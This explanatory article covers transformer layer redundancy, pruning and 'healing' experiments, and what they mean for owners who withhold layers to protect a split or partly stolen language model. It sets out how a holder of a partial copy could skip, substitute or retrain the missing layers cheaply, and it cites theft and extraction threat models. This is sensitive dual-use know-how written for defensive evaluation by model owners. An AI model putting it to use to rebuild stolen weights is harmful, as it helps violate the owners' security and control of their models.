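# Layer redundancy in transformers and what it means for protecting a partly stolen language model

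## What someone with an incomplete language model can do

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, are arranged in layers that process the text one after another. Nearly all current models use a layer design called the transformer. Anyone with a full set of weights and enough hardware can run the model, change it and pass it on. An owner who has to let a model leave the data centre may therefore withhold a few layers, hoping that the rest will be useless without them.

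Research on layer pruning gives some reason to doubt that hope. Pruning researchers shrink models by deleting layers, and they have found that they can delete many of a transformer's middle and deep layers with a modest loss on some tests, a property called layer redundancy. If a researcher can delete layers and still have a decent model, someone who never had those layers may be able to have one too. Below, the *withheld layers* are the ones the owner keeps secret, a *partial copy* is the rest of the weights, and the *holder* is whoever has the partial copy and wants a working model from it.

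### Why a missing layer leaves a path through the model

A layer here means one transformer block. It has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The model keeps one vector per token, several thousand numbers long in a large model, and this vector is the residual stream. An embedding table supplies its first value. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it:

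x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

Here x(l) is the stream as it enters layer l, and f is whatever that layer computes, with different weights in each layer. After the last layer an output matrix converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Written out for a model of L layers, the final vector is a sum:

x(L+1) = x(1) + f₁(x(1)) + f₂(x(2)) + … + f_L(x(L))

Someone with a 40-layer model that is missing layers 11 to 14 can feed x(11) straight into layer 15. This needs no adapter because the vector has the same length at every layer. The sum loses the four missing layers' terms. Less obviously, the terms from layer 15 onward also change somewhat, because layer 15 now receives x(11) without the four additions. This may hardly matter if those additions were small, but it may matter a great deal if a later layer depends on something that layer 12 added to the stream.

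In a plain chain of functions, x(l+1) = f(x(l)), each layer's output replaces its input. There is no particular reason for x(11) to resemble x(15), so removing the layers between them breaks the chain.

The contrast has some experimental support. In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, a DeepMind study, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) wiped one part of a trained image classifier at a time and counted the training steps needed to restore performance. ResNet50, a 50-layer network with residual connections, was easier to restore than AlexNet, an eight-layer network without them. This is consistent with the formula, but it is weak evidence because the two networks differ in many other ways and restoring a layer by training is not the same as skipping it.

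### Where partial copies come from

Some incomplete models come from models that run across machines nobody fully trusts. Each machine holds a stage, which is a run of consecutive layers, and passes its output vectors to the next machine. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, an essay published by the company Pluralis, wants strangers to train large models together this way. He requires that no group of participants can extract a usable model with less computing than it would take to train one, but leaves open which way of dividing the weights makes extraction hardest. A participant who controls several machines has several stages, and these fit together unless the owner keeps re-encoding them with time-varying transforms. A model can also be split between just two parties. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, describe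 devices that compute a model's first layers locally and send the resulting vectors to a server for the rest.

Someone may also have a partial copy because the vendor keeps the other layers in protected hardware. For example, a hospital that may not send patient data to an outside company wants the model on its own machines, but the vendor doesn't want the hospital's administrators or intruders to copy it. A trusted execution environment, an area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, is too slow to run a whole large model, so the vendor puts some layers inside it and leaves the others in ordinary memory. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such scheme, SOLID, which protects the first few layers. The paper compares it with other schemes, including one that protects only the last layer and one that protects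 all but the first six. In this setting, the holder of the unprotected layers can query the complete model without limit, and in SOLID's threat model they also see the vectors that the protected part outputs.

An owner may also release a model with layers removed, as in offsite-tuning, where a customer fine-tunes the reduced copy while the owner keeps the original. Someone with only the reduced copy can't query the original unless the owner also sells access to it.

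Ordinary theft can also leave someone with an incomplete model, if the thief gets away with only some of the files. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who smuggles weights out of a data centre a little at a time, and assumes that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. Whether this holds for a thief with 90% of the layers depends on how well the thief can make up for the missing 10%.

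### Skipping, substituting, retraining

The easiest approach is to skip the missing layers by connecting the layer before the gap to the layer after it, then test the model. This takes only the held weights and perhaps a few minutes. If the result is poor but not hopeless, a short fine-tuning run on ordinary text, which pruning researchers call healing, can repair some of the mismatch at the join.

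Filling the gap left by the missing layers takes more work. The holder can insert copies of neighbouring layers, which requires only the weights they already have, or add new layers with random weights and train those while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Ordinary text is enough for this training, because the new layers can be trained to help predict each next token. Querying the intact model provides more informative training targets, because the holder can then train the new layers to reproduce that model's behaviour.

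In the SOLID study, Huang and colleagues ran attacks of this second kind with about 51,000 examples from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. They also built sets of up to 500,000 examples. One version of the attack trains only the new layers, on the intact model's answers. Another trains them to reproduce the vectors that leave the protected hardware, so the attacker must be able to see those vectors. In both versions, the attacker knows the design of the missing layers but not their weights. That seems a fair assumption, because a transformer's layers are usually much alike.

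The last resort is to retrain everything, with the held weights as no more than a starting point. A third version of the SOLID attack does this on a small scale. At full scale the bill could be enormous, but it has a ceiling, which Martic and colleagues made precise. They call the task model completion and define its hardness as the expected cost of completing the model relative to the cost of training it:

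hardness(α) = min over retraining methods of E[ C′(α) / C(α) ]

C(α) is the number of training steps the original run needed to get a fraction α of the way from an untrained model's performance to its best. C′(α) is the number of steps the holder needs to reach the same level from the partial copy. The hardness lies between 0 and 1, because the holder can always discard the partial copy and train from scratch. Long's requirement for his network of strangers therefore amounts to a hardness of 1, the maximum for any choice of withheld layers.

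Under that definition, the holder has all the original training data, which someone with a stolen language model is unlikely to have. Web text is a reasonable substitute for most of it, but a worse one for the data from later phases of training, where developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Martic and colleagues found that game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning were harder to complete than image classifiers, and they attributed this to lacking a record of what the trained agent had done. It is a guess that the same holds for language models. If so, a holder with only ordinary text will recover fluent prose sooner than the skills that came from reinforcement learning.

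### The owner's question

What is the smallest withheld set for which every affordable option leaves a model not worth having? In symbols, let W be the withheld set, B the holder's budget and s(o, W) the score of the model that option o produces. Let s* be the score of the best model the holder could have without the partial copy. The owner wants the smallest W for which

max over options o that cost at most B of s(o, W) ≤ s*

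An owner who tries skipping the missing layers and gets gibberish has ruled out only that method. Martic and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own work. The amounts of retraining they measured are upper bounds on the hardness, and they think much faster retraining methods probably exist. Experiments can show that a split is unsafe, but the most they can show in its favor is that a particular set of attempts failed at a given budget.

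Huang and colleagues use a slightly different criterion in the SOLID paper. They divide the score of the attacker's replica by the score of the intact model, call the ratio R(I) for a secured set of layers I, and look for the smallest set at which R(I) is close to its value when every layer is secret. With every layer secret, the attacker has to train a whole model from random weights on a modest number of examples. That should go badly, and it did in a comparable test, where Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a small model with random weights on a billion tokens and it performed at chance. The SOLID criterion therefore requires that the partial copy give the attacker almost no help. This is stricter than many owners need, since a repaired model can score well above chance and still be worse than a free one. The criterion also assumes a particular amount of attack data, so it doesn't cover a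 holder with a thousand times as much.

### Worth having, compared with a free download

Anyone can download strong open-weight models, so a holder who spends money on a partial copy wastes it if the resulting model is worse than the best of them. This is why s* is the level of the best open-weight model and has little to do with the intact model's score.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. If the open model's estimated score has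 to be higher than the leading model's, the average lag is six months.

Newer figures fall in the same range. Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from data up to 1 September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

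These figures are probably too low. Epoch itself notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that closed labs do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap also varies by field. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models 6–7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities.

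This is a fairly low bar for the owner of a frontier model. On general tasks, withholding layers is enough if it leaves the partial copy with a lasting loss of about 8 points on Epoch's index, even if the copy still works. Delay also helps the owner, because if the holder needs half a year to repair the copy, open models may well have caught up with the original by then. By this measure, an owner whose model already trails open models has nothing to protect.

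A holder who can run a stolen frontier model can presumably also run a large open model such as Kimi K3. Mozilla's report describes the best open models as beyond the means of most people who download them. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more accelerators. Hardware matters more to the comparison with open models when the owner's model is small. The best open model that fits on a single graphics processor is 23 points below the top on the index Mozilla used, so a good closed model of that size could be worth stealing even if it is far from the frontier.

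The comparison leaves out one of the attacker's goals in the SOLID threat model, which is to study the replica's internals and find weaknesses that also work against related models. A copy could be useful for that even if it were no better at ordinary tasks than a freely downloadable model.

### Pruning research and theft

Most of the evidence on missing layers comes from research that wasn't about theft. How far it applies to a partly stolen model depends on how much the choice of missing layers and access to the full model matter. A pruning researcher has the full model, so they can measure what each layer does, delete the layers that matter least, and use the intact model as a teacher when retraining the rest. Someone with a partly stolen model is missing the layers the owner chose to withhold, and has no way to measure what those layers do.

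A model's owner can learn more from pruning that fails than from pruning that succeeds. Suppose a researcher finds eight layers of a 32-layer model that can be removed with little loss. The owner learns that those eight are a bad set to withhold, but almost nothing about other sets of eight, some of which might cripple the model. If instead even the least damaging removal of eight layers ruins the model at some task, then withholding any eight will prevent a holder who merely skips them from using the model for that task, provided the researcher really did find the least damaging set.

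Much pruning work removes a thin slice of every layer. Martic and colleagues expect such gaps to be easy to fill, because networks already learn to tolerate them through dropout, a standard training technique that switches off random parts of each layer. They therefore studied the loss of whole layers, which is also what an owner should consider withholding.

Pruning studies understate the danger in one respect. They aim for a smaller, faster model, so they have no reason to replace the layers they remove. Someone holding an incomplete model can accept a full-sized one and spend heavily on the repair. Brown and colleagues relaxed a similar constraint in weight compression, where earlier methods had to leave a model that still ran efficiently. They dropped that requirement and allowed expensive fine-tuning afterwards, which let them compress a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, to 1.15 bits per weight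 with a 1.6% loss of accuracy on MMLU. A leading method designed for efficient use degraded severely below about 2 bits.

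## Measuring how much each layer contributes

An owner choosing which layers to withhold has the whole model, so they can start as pruning researchers do, by scoring each layer on how much it changes the residual stream. The set of scores is a redundancy map. Making one requires no training or labelled data. The owner runs ordinary text through the model, records every token's vector before and after each layer, and compares the two.

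### Two measures of change

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score a layer by its Block Influence, or BI:

BI(l) = 1 − average of [ x(l) · x(l+1) / (‖x(l)‖ ‖x(l+1)‖) ]

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average is over all tokens in the sample text. A layer with a BI near 0 barely changes the direction of the stream.

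Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, use the angle itself, and measure it across a run of n layers that begins with layer l:

d(l, n) = (1/π) · arccos[ x(l) · x(l+n) / (‖x(l)‖ ‖x(l+n)‖) ]

This angular distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at a right angle and 1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Gromov and colleagues measured it only at the last token of each passage, because that is the only token whose vector depends on the whole passage. In these models, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. They averaged the distance over 10,000 passages of web text.

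In a simple example, the stream has only two numbers. The vector (3, 4) enters a layer, which adds (0.4, −0.3) and outputs (3.4, 3.7). The input has length 5, the output has length 5.025, and their dot product is 3 × 3.4 + 4 × 3.7 = 25. The cosine is therefore 25 / (5 × 5.025), or about 0.995. The angle is 5.7 degrees, the angular distance is about 0.032, and BI is about 0.005.

Both scores measure the same turn, but BI is six times smaller. For small angles, BI is about half the square of the angle in radians, so it shrinks much faster than the angle. If the layer's output had been twice as large, (0.8, −0.6), the angular distance would have doubled to 0.063 and BI would have risen almost fourfold, to 0.019. The layer's actual BI is only 0.005, even though its output is a tenth as long as the stream.

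Neither measure detects a change in length. A layer that added (3, 4) to the same input would double the stream and score zero on both. This is mostly harmless because the next layer rescales its input to a standard length before computing anything. However, every later addition then has half as much weight.

An owner who plans to withhold four layers in a row should measure the change across all four together, because single-layer scores can't simply be added together. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 0.5 to a stream of length 5. If the four additions all point the same way, at right angles to the stream, they turn it by about 22 degrees. If they are also at right angles to one another, they turn it by about 11 degrees. If the last two cancel the first two, the stream ends where it began, so the block looks redundant even though every layer changed the stream.

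### Deleting a quarter of the layers

Men and colleagues computed BI on passages from a collection of books for four open models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama2 and of Baichuan2, a mainly Chinese family. They then deleted the lowest-scoring layers, removing about a quarter of each model's parameters, and ran thirteen benchmarks in English and Chinese without retraining. A model's retention is its average score after pruning as a share of its average before. The table also gives results for two of the benchmarks, MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and XSum, in which the model summarizes an article in one sentence.

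| Model | Parameters removed | Average score | Retention | MMLU | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 27.1% | 47.78 → 41.24 | 86.31% | 45.39 → 43.96 | 19.40 → 0.67 |
| Llama2-13B | 24.6% | 55.14 → 50.53 | 91.64% | 55.00 → 54.69 | 23.45 → 17.59 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 24.2% | 57.67 → 49.08 | 85.10% | 53.87 → 45.77 | 20.82 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 24.7% | 62.31 → 54.43 | 87.35% | 59.50 → 52.11 | 25.02 → 15.14 |

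The larger Llama2 lost almost nothing on MMLU when ten of its forty layers were removed. The paper gives the pruned score as 52.2 in its introduction and 54.69 elsewhere, but the loss is small either way. The two smaller models could still answer multiple-choice questions but could hardly write a summary.

The retention figures overstate how well the pruned models perform, because even a ruined model scores above 0%. Men and colleagues also tested SliceGPT, a rival method that narrows every layer. It left Baichuan2-7B with 25.18 on MMLU and 50.33 on PIQA, roughly what guessing would score on four-option and two-option questions, and with zero on XSum. That model's retention is still 45.48%. On a scale where 45.48% counts as zero and 100% stays the same, the 85.10% in the table becomes about 73%.

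BI scores each layer separately, but the deleted layers were consecutive in all four models. Counting from 1, they were layers 22–30 of 32 in the smaller Llama2, 23–31 of 32 in the smaller Baichuan2, and 27–36 of 40 in both larger models. So the scores mostly identified a region, from about two-thirds of the way up to just below the top.

Men and colleagues compared BI with several other rules for ranking layers, and BI did best overall. A cruder rule, deleting the deepest layers first, came fairly close. It did well on MMLU but fell behind BI on perplexity, which is the exponential of a model's average loss when it predicts text, so lower is better. Another rule, which compares the length of a layer's output with the length of the stream it produces, was highly competitive with BI. This is some evidence that the ranking of layers doesn't depend on one formula.

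### Maps of different model families

Gromov and colleagues studied seven open models from four families, with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each block size, they found the block of layers that changes the direction of the residual stream least. This block was usually deep in the model, but blocks that included the very last layer changed the direction the most or nearly the most. They rescaled the measurements separately for each block size, so their heat maps show which block of a given size changes the direction least, but not how small that change is.

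*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives absolute figures for three models. In DeepSeek-7B, the angular distance falls below 0.2 after the 18th layer. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half of the layers are within 0.2 of the layer before, and in Llama2-13B the distance approaches zero across the last third of the network. By the formula above, a distance of 0.2 is a turn of 36 degrees, or a BI of about 0.19, so only the Llama2-13B figure describes layers that barely change the residual stream.

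*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) shows most clearly where the change begins. They divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the residual stream it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio stays fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle, and rises again in the last few layers. The drop is steepest in the attention sublayers. The 8 and 405 billion parameter versions show similar patterns.

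The direction of the additions changes at about the same depth. Through much of the first half, a layer's output points partly against the stream and removes something already there. From the middle on, it points partly along the stream and strengthens what is there. Deep layers get low scores partly because their outputs are relatively short, and partly because the component along the stream makes it longer without turning it, a change that neither BI nor angular distance can detect.

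Qwen models fit the pattern less well. In the first generation, Gromov and colleagues found islands of high similarity among the shallow layers, which they thought probably explained why the models tolerated less pruning. In the third generation, Csordás and colleagues found that the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models resemble Llama, with milder contrasts, but that the 32-billion-parameter model uses all its layers. Its early layers matter less than its late ones. They mostly gather information that later layers draw on, and a single layer does much of the combining. An owner who withheld early layers of Qwen 3 32B because of Llama maps would be withholding some of its less important layers.

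The last layer stands out in nearly all measurements. Men and colleagues traced this to the layer's feed-forward part in Llama2-7B. The intact model had a perplexity of 7.60 on their sample of books. Deleting the whole last layer raised it to 13.37, deleting only the feed-forward part raised it to 12.35, and deleting only the attention part raised it to 7.65. They think the last feed-forward part and the output matrix work together as a single token classifier.

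If so, tasks that don't involve predicting tokens shouldn't need the last layer, and this seems to be the case. D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, turned four language models into text encoders, which convert a passage into a vector for search or classification. They cut off the last layers, including the final one, and trained the rest for 1,000 steps. Cutting up to 30% of the layers made almost no difference. With about 80% gone, their best model's score on a set of embedding tasks fell from 64.9 to 59.8. An owner who withholds the top layers of a model therefore protects its ability to write much more than its usefulness for search.

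These maps come from open models released some time ago, and today's frontier models could look different. Within the range studied, though, redundancy shows no sign of disappearing as models improve. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the share of layers effectively used stays roughly constant as models grow. It also found no increase in models trained to reason in long chains of thought, or on harder tasks. Mapping the model in question is still much more reliable than extrapolating from these trends, and takes its owner an afternoon.

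### Deleting one layer at a time

Similarity is an indirect measure, because the owner wants to know how much worse the model gets without a given layer. To measure this directly, the owner skips a single layer by setting x(l+1) equal to x(l), runs the sample text again, and records the rise in loss. A 40-layer model needs 40 such runs, plus one with every layer in place.

The two methods mostly give similar results. When Men and colleagues deleted single layers from Llama2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, deleting layers with a higher BI tended to do more damage. Many middle and late layers made little difference, while the first layers and the last one usually mattered more. Sun and colleagues ran the same test on Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-7B and Llama2-13B, using MMLU scores to measure the effect. Beyond about the 18th layer, most single deletions lowered the score very little, and a few raised it.

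The disagreement is sharpest in Csordás and colleagues' work on Llama 3.1 70B. The vectors before and after each layer are very similar throughout that model, often with a cosine close to 1. This is because of anisotropy, a known quirk of transformers in which the vectors share a large common component, so almost any two of them point in nearly the same direction. A low BI in such a model means little by itself, and only the differences between layers are informative.

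Csordás and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time on school-level maths problems, and measured how this changed what later layers computed and the model's probabilities for the next token. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers, but it changed the probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer did. They conclude that each late layer adjusts the current prediction largely independently of the others. When they skipped a late layer only on earlier tokens, the predictions for later tokens hardly changed.

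This would explain how a late layer can be redundant on MMLU and still improve the model's predictions. A multiple-choice test checks only which of four options the model ranks highest, so removing a layer that sharpens the probabilities of thousands of other tokens can raise the loss without lowering the score. When Men and colleagues deleted nine layers from a version of Llama2-7B with its weights stored at lower precision, MMLU barely changed, at 43.35 against 43.17, while perplexity rose from 8.03 to 40.78. Arithmetic is even more sensitive to missing layers. An owner who maps the layers using only MMLU will therefore overestimate how much of the model a holder can do without.

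Deleting layers one at a time also can't show what happens when several are removed together. If two layers do much the same job, deleting either is harmless because the other still does it, but deleting both ruins the model. In *The Structural Scalpel*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) criticize pruning methods in general, including BI and angular distance, for scoring layers in isolation and ignoring how they depend on one another. The criticism only partly applies to angular distance, which covers a whole block of layers, but it still measures only the difference between the vectors entering and leaving the block, not the effect on the model's output.

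Their alternative puts a soft switch on every layer:

o(l) = m(l) · Layer(o(l−1)) + (1 − m(l)) · o(l−1)

Here o(l) is the stream after layer l, and the switch m(l) is 1 to keep the layer or 0 to skip it. The switches follow a smooth curve that dips towards 0 over one unbroken run of layers. Lu and colleagues use gradient descent to move the dip to where the output probabilities differ least from the intact model's on 3,000 short samples of web text. This finds a block of layers to delete without trying every position. With a short repair afterwards, the method beat the older ones in their tests. With a quarter of Llama2-13B removed, retention was about 92%, some 3 points above the best competing method.

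The saving matters less to an owner than to a pruning researcher, because a 40-layer model has only 31 possible blocks of ten consecutive layers and the owner of an expensive model can afford to test them all.

### Why deep layers turn the stream so little

Most of the explanations start from a design choice called pre-layer normalisation, or pre-norm, which nearly all current language models use. Each part of a layer rescales its input to a standard length before computing anything. In simplified form:

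x(l+1) = x(l) + f(Norm(x(l)))

The rescaling applies only to the copy of the stream that f receives. The stream itself keeps its full length and grows as layers add to it. Because f's input is always a standard size, its output doesn't automatically grow with the stream, so each addition is smaller relative to the total.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) has a simple version of the arithmetic. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction, the expected squared length of the sum is the number of layers, so after L layers the stream has a length of about √L. After 9 layers the length is 3, and another unit-length addition at right angles to the stream turns it by 18 degrees, for a BI of 0.05. After 64 layers the length is 8, and the same addition turns the stream by 7 degrees, for a BI below 0.01. Layer 65 would need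 an output about as long as the stream to have the influence that an early layer had.

Men and colleagues derive much the same result for a model before training. Training could undo this result, since later layers could learn to produce larger outputs. Csordás and colleagues point out that most developers train with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, which counteracts this growth. In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' outputs grew with depth, but more slowly than the residual stream.

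The older design, post-norm, rescales the stream itself after each addition, so a late addition counts for as much as an early one. If pre-norm causes the redundancy, post-norm models shouldn't have it in their deep layers. Sun and colleagues found that deleting deep layers from BERT-Large, a post-norm model from 2018, hurt it badly, while deleting early layers did much less harm. But BERT also differs from modern language models in many other ways.

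The better evidence comes from two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where the normalisation sits. The post-norm model had similar early layers and distinct, important deep ones, and the pre-norm model had the reverse. Deleting almost any single layer after the first from the pre-norm model caused negligible loss of accuracy on a set of easy science questions. The comparison is clean, but models that small may not have had much accuracy to lose.

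An owner who uses post-norm to make every layer contribute may have trouble training the model. *Mix-LN* (2024) explains that post-norm's rescaling also shrinks the training signal as it travels back to the early layers, so they learn poorly. Men and colleagues trained their own post-norm model for comparison, and its training broke down after about 26 billion tokens.

Researchers disagree about how fast the stream grows. In the abstract of *The Curse of Depth*, Sun and colleagues describe the growth in variance, roughly the squared length, as exponential, but their mathematics only places it between linear and exponential. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth. The rate matters because a layer's influence fades slowly under linear growth, as in the √L example, while under exponential growth a deep layer soon becomes almost an identity map, whose output is nearly a copy of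 its input. Sun and colleagues argue that such layers contribute little to learning, and they propose a small change to training that slows the growth. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) still lists the growth among the known drawbacks of pre-norm.

Growth of the residual stream probably doesn't fully explain the decline in each layer's relative contribution. Growth alone predicts a gradual decline, but Csordás and colleagues found a sharp drop near the middle of Llama 3.1. At about the same depth, the model's provisional prediction, which they read by applying the output matrix early, starts to converge on its final one. Training seems to have given the second half a different role, refining a prediction that is already mostly formed. This refinement involves small adjustments, regardless of the stream's length.

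### Computations that a small angle can hide

A small change in direction can carry a computation that the rest of the model needs. In the worked example, a layer turned (3, 4) into (3.4, 3.7), which gave it a BI of 0.005. Suppose a later layer multiplies the first number by 4, subtracts 3 times the second, and acts on the result. It gets 4 × 3.4 − 3 × 3.7 = 2.5 with the earlier layer in place, and 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0 without it, so the whole signal comes from a layer with a BI near zero. A real stream has thousands of dimensions, so it can hold many signals of this kind.

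Averages can hide important work too. A layer that leaves the stream unchanged on 99 tokens in 100 and turns it by 60 degrees on the other has a BI of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, the same as a layer that turns every token by 5.7 degrees. If that one token is where the model carries a digit or closes a bracket, the layer is essential for some tasks and irrelevant to the rest. For this reason, Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect of each skipped layer instead of the average. An owner can do the same, and can also run the map on text from the tasks that most need protecting.

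A high score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because BI and angular distance describe the damage from removing a layer before any repair is done.

The holder can't score every layer correctly. With layers 11 to 14 missing, they can score the first ten correctly, but they can't compute the angle across the gap because they don't know x(15). For layers above the gap, they can only get scores for the damaged model.

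However, a participant who controls the machines on both sides of a gap can compare the genuine vectors, unless the owner re-encodes them. An attacker who sees what enters and leaves the protected hardware can also compare the genuine vectors.

Other holders can make an informed guess from public models. Deep layers are redundant in most model families. Lu and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of seven pruning criteria, in which removing the last several layers worked better than many more elaborate criteria. An openly released smaller model from the same family may be a closer guide. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. That result covers only one pair of models, and a large model can differ greatly from smaller ones in its family,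 as Qwen 3 32B does.

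## Testing whether the withheld layers can be skipped

A redundancy map suggests which layers a holder could do without, but an owner who already has a split in mind can simply try it. The test has five steps:

1. Score the intact model on the chosen tasks and record its next-token loss on fresh text.
2. Delete exactly the layers to be withheld and join the two ends. In most software the layers sit in a list, so this only means building a shorter list.
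3. Repeat the measurements on the shortened model.
4. Heal the shortened model on text that a holder could get, without using the intact model as a teacher unless the holder could query it.
5. Repeat the measurements, and compare the better of the two results with the best open-weight model.

Pruning researchers follow nearly the same steps, except that they pick the layers that will be missed least.

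### Seven models without their most similar layers

The main evidence comes from Gromov and colleagues, whose study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They deleted the block of n consecutive layers with the smallest angular distance and joined the layers on either side. They repeated this for increasing values of n, with and without healing.

The healing took little compute. It trained only small add-on matrices, called low-rank adapters, in the feed-forward parts, while the original weights stayed frozen and stored at 4 bits each. Each run took 5,000 steps on a public collection of web text, with 16 passages per step. Passages were 2,048 tokens long for the smaller models and 4,096 for the larger ones, so a run used about 164 million or 328 million tokens. Every experiment fitted on a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory.

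As the gap grew, MMLU scores stayed fairly flat and then dropped suddenly to chance level, 25%. The table shows roughly where the drop occurred. Gromov and colleagues give one threshold per model family as a share of the layers, and the layer counts are calculated from those shares.

| Model | Layers | MMLU falls to chance with this share missing | Layers missing at that point | Healing tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
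| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 45–55% | 14–18 | 164M |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 45–55% | 18–22 | 328M |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 45–55% | 36–44 | 328M |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 35% | 11 | 164M |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 32 | 25% | 8 | 164M |
| Qwen-7B | 32 | 20% | 6 | 164M |
| Qwen-14B | 40 | 20% | 8 | 328M |

Healing raised MMLU scores only modestly and moved the drop to a slightly larger gap. It mattered more on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of text, where the healed models' scores also stayed flat and then fell suddenly.

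Size explains only part of the variation. Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B have the same number of layers and about the same number of parameters, but Mistral could lose nearly twice as many layers. Within the Llama-2 family, the larger models tolerated layer removal better. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may have had more training relative to their size and so have less redundancy, or that deeper models may just tolerate losing more layers. Which explanation is right matters for predicting how newer models respond to pruning, because longer training would make them harder to prune, while extra depth would make them easier to prune.

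### A sudden fall in MMLU and a slow rise in loss

Next-token loss behaved differently from MMLU. Gromov and colleagues divided the loss by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so that a model guessing uniformly among all tokens scores 1, whatever its vocabulary size. Without healing, the loss jumped towards 1 at about the same gap where MMLU collapsed. After healing, it rose slowly and in proportion to the number of missing layers, with no jump where MMLU fell to chance. In Llama-2-70B this slow rise continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone.

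Gromov and colleagues leave open why healing removes the jump in loss but not the one in MMLU accuracy. A plausible explanation is that the loss is an average over all tokens, many of which a model can predict from the previous few words. Answering an MMLU question depends on finding the relevant fact and matching it to an option. A healed model could lose that ability without much effect on its average loss.

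An owner who watches only the loss could therefore mistake a copy that fails MMLU for a nearly intact one. MMLU alone can also mislead, because a copy that fails it may still do well on other tests. *E³-Pruner* (Yuan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) removed 60% of the layers of Llama-2-7B, more than the threshold in the table, and healed the rest on half a billion tokens with the intact model as teacher. The pruned model's MMLU score was close to random, but it still scored 88.4 on SciQ, a set of science questions, against 94.0 for the intact model. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, it scored 71.2 against 78.1.

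A copy like that would still be far worse than a free model. Most owners therefore shouldn't use chance on MMLU (25%) as their threshold, because a copy may fall below the best open model while still scoring well above 25%.

### Removing the deepest layers without consulting the full model

One experiment by Gromov and colleagues comes close to simulating theft. They dropped the similarity measurements and always removed the deepest layers except the last. For example, removing 20 layers from Llama-2-70B this way means cutting layers 60 to 79 and keeping layer 80. Applying this rule doesn't require running the full model, or even loading it.

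Without healing, the simple rule did much worse than the similarity-based choice. Its MMLU and BoolQ scores fell quickly towards chance as the gap grew, and its loss started to climb steeply after only a few deletions. After healing, the difference almost vanished. The similarity-based choice kept slightly more accuracy before the collapse, while the simple rule perhaps delayed the collapse to a slightly larger gap. The loss curves nearly coincided, with the similarity-based choice having marginally lower loss throughout.

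The simple rule matters here mainly because an owner might choose to withhold the same layers that the rule removes, those just below the top. The holder would then have the same starting point as this experiment, with the remaining weights, public web text and one graphics processor. An owner who tested this split only before healing would have seen reassuring scores and wrongly concluded that the split protected the model.

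Gromov and colleagues conclude that healing mainly repairs the mismatch at the join and adds little new knowledge. If they are right, a holder can benefit from healing without the original training data. This would also help the owner, because healing shouldn't restore a skill that existed only in the missing layers.

Results from Lu and colleagues weakly support the same conclusion. After cutting a quarter of the layers from Llama-2-7B, they fine-tuned only the two layers on either side of the cut, using about 50,000 instructions with answers. Average accuracy was 47.5%, against 43.2% with low-rank adapters, and training took 87 minutes instead of 133 on their four processors. However, the two layers hold about 10% of the model's parameters, while the adapters trained only 0.3%, so the advantage may have come from training more weights, regardless of where they were.

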